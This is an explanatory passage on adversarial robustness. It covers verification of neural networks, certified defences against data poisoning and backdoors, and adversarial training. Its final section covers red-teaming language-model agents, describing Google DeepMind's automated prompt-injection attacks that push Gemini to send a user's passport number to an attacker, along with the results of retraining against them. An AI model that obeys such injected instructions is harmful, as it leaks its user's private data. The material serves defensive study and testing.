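Suppose the inputs are x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so each input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A small network has two neurons with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

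h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5.

The network blocks a message when the score is above zero. The unaltered message scores 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The intervals are:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

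The range includes negative scores, so the method cannot rule out an attack. Yet no attack exists, because the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which needs both inputs at 0.4, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ at 0.6, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. In a deep network, this error can build up from layer to layer.

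A verifier can get tighter bounds by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this into the score gives

score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.7 ≥ 0.1,

which proves that the message stays blocked. Larger networks also need lines below the curve, and several slopes are valid for those. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, so it uses much the same kind of search as an attacker, but to improve a proof.

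When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases. In the example, it could split on whether x₁ is greater than x₂. If x₁ ≤ x₂, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.3. If x₁ > x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the score equals 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, which has a minimum of 0.1. Neither case needs any approximation. But 20 undecided neurons can produce more than a million combinations, so the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is good enough and splits only the rest.

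### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers measure the field's progress in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports eleven. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

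SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, ran PGD and then calculated bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Most of the extra techniques in a modern verifier therefore seem to go into proving that no counterexample exists, while a standard attack finds most of the counterexamples that do exist.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this network, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. This is an advance on 2019, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that smoothing was the only certified defence feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures. But 18 properties of one network are a small sample, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition also set 200 problems on two vision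 transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, where input values could change by at most one step on the 0–255 scale. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them within the limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark and removed the problems that a simpler method could easily prove. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs checking because the benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples and so might not expose a faulty verifier.

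Networks that are easy to verify usually come from certified training, in which the developer includes interval bounds in the loss. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are four of them:

| Data and L∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
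| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The loss of accuracy at 8/255 is severe. At the same limit, Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD. The 45.8% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, whereas the 35.49% is a lower bound.

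The two networks tested at 2/255 show how computing time affects the result. The wide one has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to about 74.6%, compared with 66.04% to about 72.6% for the other. The wide network may well be more robust, with a lower certified accuracy only because the verifier ran out of time. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, after spending nearly 35 days of running time on them.

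Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One of these was α,β-CROWN, with a single error on a benchmark built to hide counterexamples from ordinary attacks. Rounding errors are another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, developers who depend on a certificate would benefit from running a second verifier.

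Verification seems most useful when a model has few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each have five inputs and 300 neurons. A property of these networks can cover a whole range of flight conditions instead of a tiny region around one photograph. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 139 of the benchmark's 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

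### Votes that limit the effect of poison

Guarantees against poisoning answer a different question: could a limited number of bad training samples have changed this prediction? Filters that look for suspicious samples can miss a new kind of poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) instead limit how much of the model each sample can affect:

1. Divide the training data into k separate parts, using a rule that depends only on the sample itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
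2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random seed, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input. If two classes tie, choose the one with the lower class number.

An inserted or deleted sample changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. The attacker gains most when a changed vote moves from the winner to its rival, which narrows the gap by two. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and after 20 it is tied. The prediction therefore tolerates 20 inserted or deleted samples if the winning class has the lower number, and 19 if it doesn't. In general, the number tolerated is

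⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival has the lower class number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the developer uses the rival that gives the smallest result. Altering an existing sample counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The 70–30 vote therefore tolerates only nine or ten altered samples.

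The developer can calculate this without a clean dataset. If the data already contains 15 inserted samples and the vote is 70 to 30, removing those samples could not change the prediction, so clean data would have produced the same one.

Levine and Feizi measured how many inserted or deleted samples the method tolerated for at least half of the test images:

| Training data | Number of models | Clean accuracy | Samples tolerated |
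| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

Splitting the training data among more models raises the maximum guarantee, which is k/2 altered samples for k models, but leaves each model less data to learn from. On MNIST, a model trained on about 20 images is right only half the time, yet the combined vote of 3,000 such models is accurate. CIFAR-10 is harder, and splitting the data further lowers both accuracy and the guarantee. A guarantee against nine altered samples covers 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. For a spam filter that learns from incoming mail, that is almost no protection, because a spammer can send thousands of messages.

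The method does much better against attackers who can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images and only the labels have to be divided up. With 1,000 models, the guarantee covered up to 392 changed labels for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at 89.02% clean accuracy. This would suit a developer who trusts the images but buys the labels from outside. It gives no guarantee against clean-label poisoning, which alters the images and leaves the labels correct.

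Partitioning can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. Partitioning also reduces retraining, since a developer who discovers a bad sample has to retrain only the model that used it.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each sample to train several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when combined with the most data-efficient learner. If this unproven conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from models that learn from fewer samples rather than from better voting.

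### Following poison through a training run

For developers who don't want to train and run hundreds of models, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model and calculates bounds on its parameters throughout training. This is similar to interval propagation through a network, except that the bounds pass from one training step to the next.

Consider a model with one parameter θ that gives an input x the score θx and blocks it if the score is above 0.5. It has four training examples, each with x = 1 and label 1, and the attacker may move one label up or down by 0.5. The average label is then between 0.875 and 1.125. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses a squared-error loss, so that each step moves θ 40% of the way towards the average label:

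- After one step, clean training gives θ = 0.4, and poisoned training can give anything from 0.35 to 0.45.
- After two steps, clean training gives 0.64. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.52 to 0.76 for poisoned training.

Every value in the final range is above 0.5, so no permitted poison can stop this model from blocking an input with x = 1. The true range after two steps is narrower, from 0.56 to 0.72. Interval arithmetic overestimates it by treating θ and its gradient as if they varied independently. Real training can take many thousands of steps, so the bounds may become too wide to prove anything.

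Sosnin and colleagues offer two alternatives that are tighter but need more computation. Polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, can represent relationships between parameters but require solving several optimisation problems at every step. Mixed-integer constraints are the most precise, but solving them exactly can take too long to be practical except on small problems.

The main theoretical result is that if a model behaves acceptably for every parameter value in any valid range, it behaves acceptably after training on any permitted version of the data. The framework covers attacks that change a limited number of samples within set bounds, remove them, or replace them with new ones. It also covers attackers who know the architecture, the data and the training settings.

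The method assumes that the initial parameters, data order and settings stay the same, so a developer who reshuffles the data or adjusts the learning rate at the next update needs a new certificate. It can analyse an existing training procedure without dividing the data, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining it with voting. For now, it seems better suited to small models with short, fixed training runs than to continual retraining of large ones.

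### Changes that matter outside the proof

A certificate covers only changes within a set limit, and the limits that verifiers can handle are often far from what an attacker would do. In MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly while it looks at an object. This is more realistic than changing every pixel independently, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forward or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

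Text raises a different problem because there is no simple way to list every sentence with the same meaning. The safeNLP benchmark rewrites a sentence in several ways, converts each version into 30 numbers and draws a box around the results. A verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, far smaller than the language models behind today's leading chatbots.

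Proofs about altered inputs also take the trained parameters as given. If someone has planted a backdoor in the model, a verifier can correctly prove that small changes to a clean picture of a stop sign don't affect the model's answer. The attacker can still activate the backdoor by putting a bright yellow sticker on the sign, because the sticker is a much larger change than the proof covers.

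## Retraining classifiers on adversarial examples

Developers can use the adversarial examples they find as training data. In adversarial training, an attack alters the training inputs and the model learns to give the correct answers for the altered inputs. This does not prove that the model is robust, but on CIFAR-10 it has reduced clean accuracy much less than the certified training described above.

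### Attacking the model as it learns

Ordinary training looks for parameters ω that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this calculation:

minimise over ω the average of [ max L(ω, x + δ, y) ],

where the average covers the training examples and the maximum covers every change δ no larger than ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on what the attack finds. If the loss were small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low loss in practice is encouraging but guarantees nothing.

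For the team's CIFAR-10 network, one training step worked like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current parameters. The team used seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a total limit of 8.
3. Keep the original labels. An altered picture of a horse is still labelled "horse".
4. Compute the loss on the altered images and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it.
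5. Discard the altered images and attack the next batch with the new parameters.

With ε = 0.07, the altered spam message (0.33, 0.27, 0.03) gets through the earlier mail filter with a score of −0.02. One update on this message, with logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weights from 2, −1 and 3 to about 2.017, −0.986 and 3.002, and the constant from −0.5 to about −0.45. The altered message now scores 0.04, so the filter blocks it, and the spammer needs an ε of about 0.077 instead of 0.067. But most of the improvement comes from the change in the constant, which raises the score of every message by 0.05. The filter would now also block a legitimate message that used to score −0.03. Training on legitimate messages lowers the constant again, so the final filter is a compromise between blocking altered spam and letting legitimate mail through.

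Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the model's parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a typical neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

Adversarial training requires a strong enough attack and a large enough network. In experiments, networks trained with FGSM at a large ε learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

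### TRADES and the price of stability

Adversarial training as described so far has no setting for how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the errors under attack into two groups. Some inputs are wrong before anyone alters them, and others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

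minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ is any input within ε of x. The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how far the model's output on x′ differs from its own output on x, and the factor 1/λ sets the price of that difference.

Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the attacked version. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A common choice for the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Here it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With 1/λ = 1, the second term makes up about two thirds of the total loss. With 1/λ = 6, it makes up more than nine tenths, so training mainly acts to stabilize the output.

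The attack in TRADES maximizes the difference between the model's outputs at x and x′. This difference and its gradient are both zero when x′ = x, so Zhang and colleagues start each attack from x plus a tiny amount of random noise.

They measured the effect of the price on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, attacking it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on a 0–1 scale, which is almost exactly 8/255:

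| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As robustness increases, each further gain sacrifices more clean accuracy. Raising the robustness setting from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 2 to 5 added only 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST, an easier task tested at ε = 0.1, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

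With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack. TRADES had lower clean accuracy, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%.

### Repairing a model that is already in use

Full adversarial training generates new adversarial examples for every batch, usually from the beginning of training. The owner of a deployed model often uses less computation by collecting the failures from a test, adding them to the training data and continuing training from the current parameters. These adversarial examples stay fixed while the model changes, so the updated model may classify all of them correctly and still fail on new ones that the same attack would find.

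Durán and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared several ways of doing this kind of repair. They used five image datasets and small networks of four to nine layers. For each dataset they attacked part of the training set with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and added the results to the original images. They then compared three retraining configurations:

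- training a new model from scratch on the original and adversarial images;
- starting from the existing model and training on the original and adversarial images;
- starting from the existing model and training on the adversarial images only, which they call adversarial fine-tuning.

They also tested six ways of choosing which images to train on first. Neuron coverage prioritizes images that activate more of the network's neurons. Two "surprise" measures prioritize images that produce internal activations unlike those of the training data. DeepGini and softmax entropy prioritize images with uncertain predictions, and random order is the baseline. DeepGini is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. It is 0.62 for class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and about 0.04 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

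The uncertainty measures gave the best accuracy in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and configuration. They were also by far the cheapest to compute, at under a minute per dataset, while neuron coverage took between 71 minutes and seven hours. These are the results with softmax entropy, with the number of images used to reach the best accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Before retraining | From scratch, all images | From existing model, all images | From existing model, adversarial only |
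| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German traffic signs | 84.8% | 97.5% (15,750) | 96.1% (12,250) | 96.0% (2,850) |
| Intel scenes | 68.7% | 75.0% (11,900) | 74.0% (10,500) | 72.0% (3,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 66.4% (43,200) | 64.3% (26,400) | 63.6% (5,100) |
| MNIST | 97.7% | 99.0% (11,200) | 99.1% (14,000) | 99.0% (3,060) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.4% | 90.6% (44,800) | 90.9% (42,000) | 90.7% (6,120) |

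Durán and colleagues recommend the middle option, which starts from the existing model and retrains it on all the images, ordered by uncertainty. They report accuracy gains of up to 14.4%, but this is a relative figure. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.7% to 66.0%, or 8.3 percentage points, using one of the surprise measures. The choice of measure also mattered less than the recommendation suggests, since random order in the recommended configuration came within half a percentage point of softmax entropy on three of the five datasets.

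Fine-tuning on adversarial images alone looks surprisingly good in this table, given how few images it used. But Durán and colleagues found it unstable, and a model trained only on new examples may become worse at classifying ordinary ones, a problem known as forgetting. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2023), a reviewer raised this problem and also doubted whether results from such simple models and datasets would carry over to larger ones. The accuracy figures can't show whether forgetting occurred because they combine clean and attacked images in one number.

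The larger problem is that the attacks in the retraining study must have been very mild. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked, so the original MNIST model's 97.7% accuracy means that it still classified at least 95% of the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone, at ε = 0.3. Durán and colleagues also describe no new attack on the retrained models, and they picked the best of 20 training-set sizes by looking at the test results. I therefore read the study as good evidence that uncertainty is a way to rank training images with little computation, but as almost no evidence about how well the retrained models resist an attacker.

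The remedy is to repeat the cycle with new attacks on each retrained model. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, showed that under certain conditions retraining on evasion attacks minimises an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable against the attacker. Their framework works with any learning algorithm, so it can also retrain spam or malware filters that aren't neural networks. In their experiments, it made classifiers much more robust with little loss of overall accuracy.

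A retrained classifier can pass its own tests and still leave the larger system unsafe. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes an image classifier in a simulated car's emergency braking system. Adding the misclassified images to the training set produced models with about 92% validation accuracy. The car then braked earlier and at impact was moving more slowly, but it still hit an obstacle positioned to cause a failure. A team that repairs one component should therefore retest the whole system.

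### What adversarial training costs

Most of the extra computing time goes into the attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times. Some faster methods lose little robustness. On RobustBench, three methods designed for speed have robust accuracies between 43.21% and 44.83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' slower method. All four have much lower robust accuracy than the current leaders.

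Clean accuracy usually falls too. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The same can happen outside image classification. *DODEM* (2023), which tests defences for industrial sensor systems, reports that adversarial retraining greatly reduced prediction errors under attack but significantly increased them on clean data. For a system that is almost never attacked, the added errors on clean data could outweigh the gain in robustness.

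Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which the model keeps improving on attacked training images while its robust accuracy on new images falls. Suppose robust accuracy on held-out images climbs to 52% and then slips to 46%, while on the training images it keeps rising to 80%. A developer who watches only the training loss will release the worse model. The simplest protection is to test the model on attacked held-out images at regular intervals, keep the version that does best, and measure the final result on a separate test set. More and better data also help. Bartoldson and colleagues found that overfitting began sooner when they trained on lower-quality synthetic images.

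Finally, the protection is narrow. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just above that value. Training on small L∞ changes includes no examples like a sticker that completely changes a few dozen pixels, because each of those pixels changes by more than the limit. Training on several kinds of attack widens the protection, but each kind adds computation and the attacker can still choose another. Similarly, for language models, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that adversarial training improved during 2025 but that attackers still routinely found new ways to elicit harmful behaviour.

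### The leaderboard and the limits of scale

RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' model ranks first in a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from 2 April 2026, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table below shows the progress up to that result. The 2020 entries come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and the 2023 entry from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

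| Model | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 entry | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 entry, same architecture | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 entry | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

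The table has no entries from after 2024, which might mean that progress has stalled, or only that researchers have stopped submitting models. MeanSparse modified the leading model after training and reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%, below the original model's accuracy. Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. In a copy of RobustBench from 3 April 2026, the leading model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

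Bartoldson and colleagues reached first place by studying how best to use a fixed amount of computing power for training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, number of images, and image quality. The formulas suggested that earlier record holders had used too little data and networks that were too large. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the previous record holder, beat it by about one point using the same amount of computing power for training.

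The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computing power and data developers use. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record model took a little over 10²¹ calculations. These predictions are a long extrapolation and assume the same kind of network and training method, so a better method could make the computing estimate irrelevant.

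Another explanation for the 90% ceiling is that some attacks change what an image shows. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and on average they were right on only about 64%. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or replaced it with something that looked like another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from the team that built the model are a very small sample, but the finding undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct answer.

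### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Zhang and colleagues give a simple case in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and label the stripes alternately "negative" and "positive". A classifier that labels every stripe correctly is right about every unaltered point, but an attacker can always move a point into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that labels every point "positive" is right half the time, and no attack can change its output, so its accuracy and robust accuracy are both 50%.

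The mathematics is correct, but the example depends on a perturbation budget large enough to change a point's true label. The altered point is then invalid in the same sense as Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 images. If invalid images cause most of the unavoidable conflict, the conflict affects roughly 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, and a smaller or better-designed budget would reduce it.

The leaderboard suggests that much of the remaining trade-off comes from a shortage of data. The two 2020 entries in the table use the same architecture, and additional images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. Capacity seems to help most when there is enough data to use it. With additional images, moving to this architecture from a much smaller network raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%. Without them, moving to it from a moderately smaller network raised robust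 accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%, although the comparison is uneven because the difference in size was smaller.

The additional images don't all need human labels, because the stability term in TRADES only compares the model's predictions on each image with its predictions on an attacked version. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels the extra images and a second model learns to match those labels while staying stable under attack. A mail provider could use its many unlabelled messages in the same way, but spammers wrote some of them and could use them to influence the training.

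When the data and network are fixed, raising 1/λ still increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, so the developer has to choose a balance. Even among the best CIFAR-10 models, an ensemble with 95.19% clean accuracy has 69.71% robust accuracy, about four points below the most robust model. The sensible setting depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each kind of error does. For a spam filter, errors on clean inputs may well do more harm because they can block legitimate mail.

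## Testing and retraining language models and agents

Adversarial training works for an image classifier because pixels can change by tiny amounts without changing the picture's label. This doesn't carry over to a language model, because its input is made of discrete tokens that can't change by tiny amounts, and replacing one can change the correct response.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't move a token slightly towards a different one, so PGD can't take its usual small steps. Trying every combination is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 20 places, and an attacker who writes a whole e-mail or web page has far more than 20 to fill.

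Testers of language models write down what the model must not do, because a request such as summarising an inbox has many good answers rather than a single correct label. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, hidden text might make an agent forward the user's mail. The agent could still write a perfect summary, so the tester has to check its actions as well as its answer.

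A model that refuses every harmful request can still follow an injected instruction. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the injected instruction often looks legitimate to the model. Forwarding an e-mail, for example, is an ordinary task, and it is wrong in an injection only because the user didn't ask for it.

### The parts of a test

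A test needs a list of forbidden outcomes, a source of attacks, an environment for the model to work in, and a grader.

The forbidden outcomes should be specific. "The agent sends the user's passport number to an address the attacker controls" is much easier to check than "the agent leaks data". The tester must also specify what the attacker can change, since no perturbation bound ε limits the attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets an automated attacker rewrite one tool response or a few unprivileged files in each task. The attacker may alter a search result, for example, but not the search tool or the user's settings.

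Attacks can come from people, other language models or optimisation algorithms. People are good at thinking up new kinds of attack, but they are slow. Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, then couldn't keep up with new versions of the model. A language model can write an attack, read the target's response and try again. An optimisation algorithm changes the text piece by piece and keeps the changes that bring the target closer to the forbidden outcome.

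The environment imitates the real product. For an e-mail agent, it contains a mailbox, working functions for reading and sending mail, and invented private data. A useful attack has to work on many mailboxes, because the attacker doesn't know what private data the victim has or exactly what the victim will ask. Shi and colleagues describe the attacker's problem in roughly this form:

maximise over a the average of S(M(u, d, a), d).

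Here, a is the attacker's text, u is the user's request, d is the private data, and M(u, d, a) is what the model does after reading all three. S is 1 if the model carries out the forbidden action with the right data, and 0 otherwise. The average covers all the requests and data the attacker might meet. The attacker has to search on invented examples instead of real ones, much as someone designing a sticker for a road sign averages over simulated views.

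Because S is either 0 or 1, a failed attack doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. Some interfaces also reveal the probability of each possible output, which makes progress much easier to measure. If a new wording raises the probability of the forbidden action from 0.1% to 0.4%, the attack still fails almost every time, but the attacker knows the new wording is better.

A short program can often grade injections by checking whether the agent called the forbidden function with the right data. Jailbreaks usually need a language model that compares the reply with a written rubric, and its mistakes directly affect the reported success rate. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply.

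### Gemini: retraining the model on its own failures

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In a typical scenario from Shi and colleagues, a user whose passport number appears earlier in the conversation asks Gemini to summarise an e-mail or a calendar invitation. The attacker wrote it and wants Gemini to send him the number. The team generated 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, developed injections on some of them and measured success on 500 others.

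Three attacks searched for injections:

- **Actor-Critic** uses one language model to write an injection and another to suggest improvements, based on the probability that Gemini will take the forbidden action.
- **Beam Search** starts with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that raise the same probability. The result is partly gibberish.
- **TAP**, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only Gemini's final output. It scores a failed attempt by counting how many characters separate that output from the forbidden function call.

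TAP's score is an imperfect workaround for the missing probabilities. Gemini often made the forbidden call but sent the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the private data. Shi and colleagues couldn't tell whether injections that produced this result were worth developing further.

A version of Gemini 2.0 without defences was easy to attack. In every scenario, at least one attack produced a single injection that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations, and TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly all scenarios. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

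The team then tried eight defences that left the model unchanged. One filter blocked retrieved text that a language model rated as improbable. Even with the filter at a setting that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Four of the defences changed the prompt, and the most successful of these followed the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information. Explaining prompt injection to the model before it read the retrieved text was much less effective.

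The team first tested these defences with injections built against the undefended model, then repeated the search with each defence in place so that the attacks could adapt. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the original injections in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight, the original injections worked better, probably because the defence gave the search a poor signal without making the model safer. This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers and is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

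For Gemini 2.5, DeepMind added its attacks to the model's training:

1. The team generated varied conversations with many different tools, topics and kinds of private data.
2. It used the three attacks to find successful injections, and a language model rewrote these into thousands more in different styles and settings.
3. It produced a safe response to each injection and fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs.

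The third step produces replies for the model to learn from, which take the place of the labels in ordinary adversarial training. DeepMind gave Gemini the same conversation with the warning added, then used a separate classifier to remove any reply that still followed the injected instructions. It trained Gemini to give the remaining replies without the warning. Because Gemini had generated these replies itself, training on them was less likely to disturb its other behaviour. DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and so doesn't need an example reply to copy.

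These are the success rates of new attacks the team ran on the retrained model. The training data included the e-mail function but not the calendar function.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-mail | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
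| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that retraining reduced the average attack success rate by about 47%, but the drop is in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. A real attacker would use the best attack, and retraining nearly halved the best attack's success rate for the e-mail function but barely changed it for the calendar function. The average fell so far largely because retraining almost eliminated successful Beam Search attacks, which use strings of random tokens that look quite unlike ordinary text.

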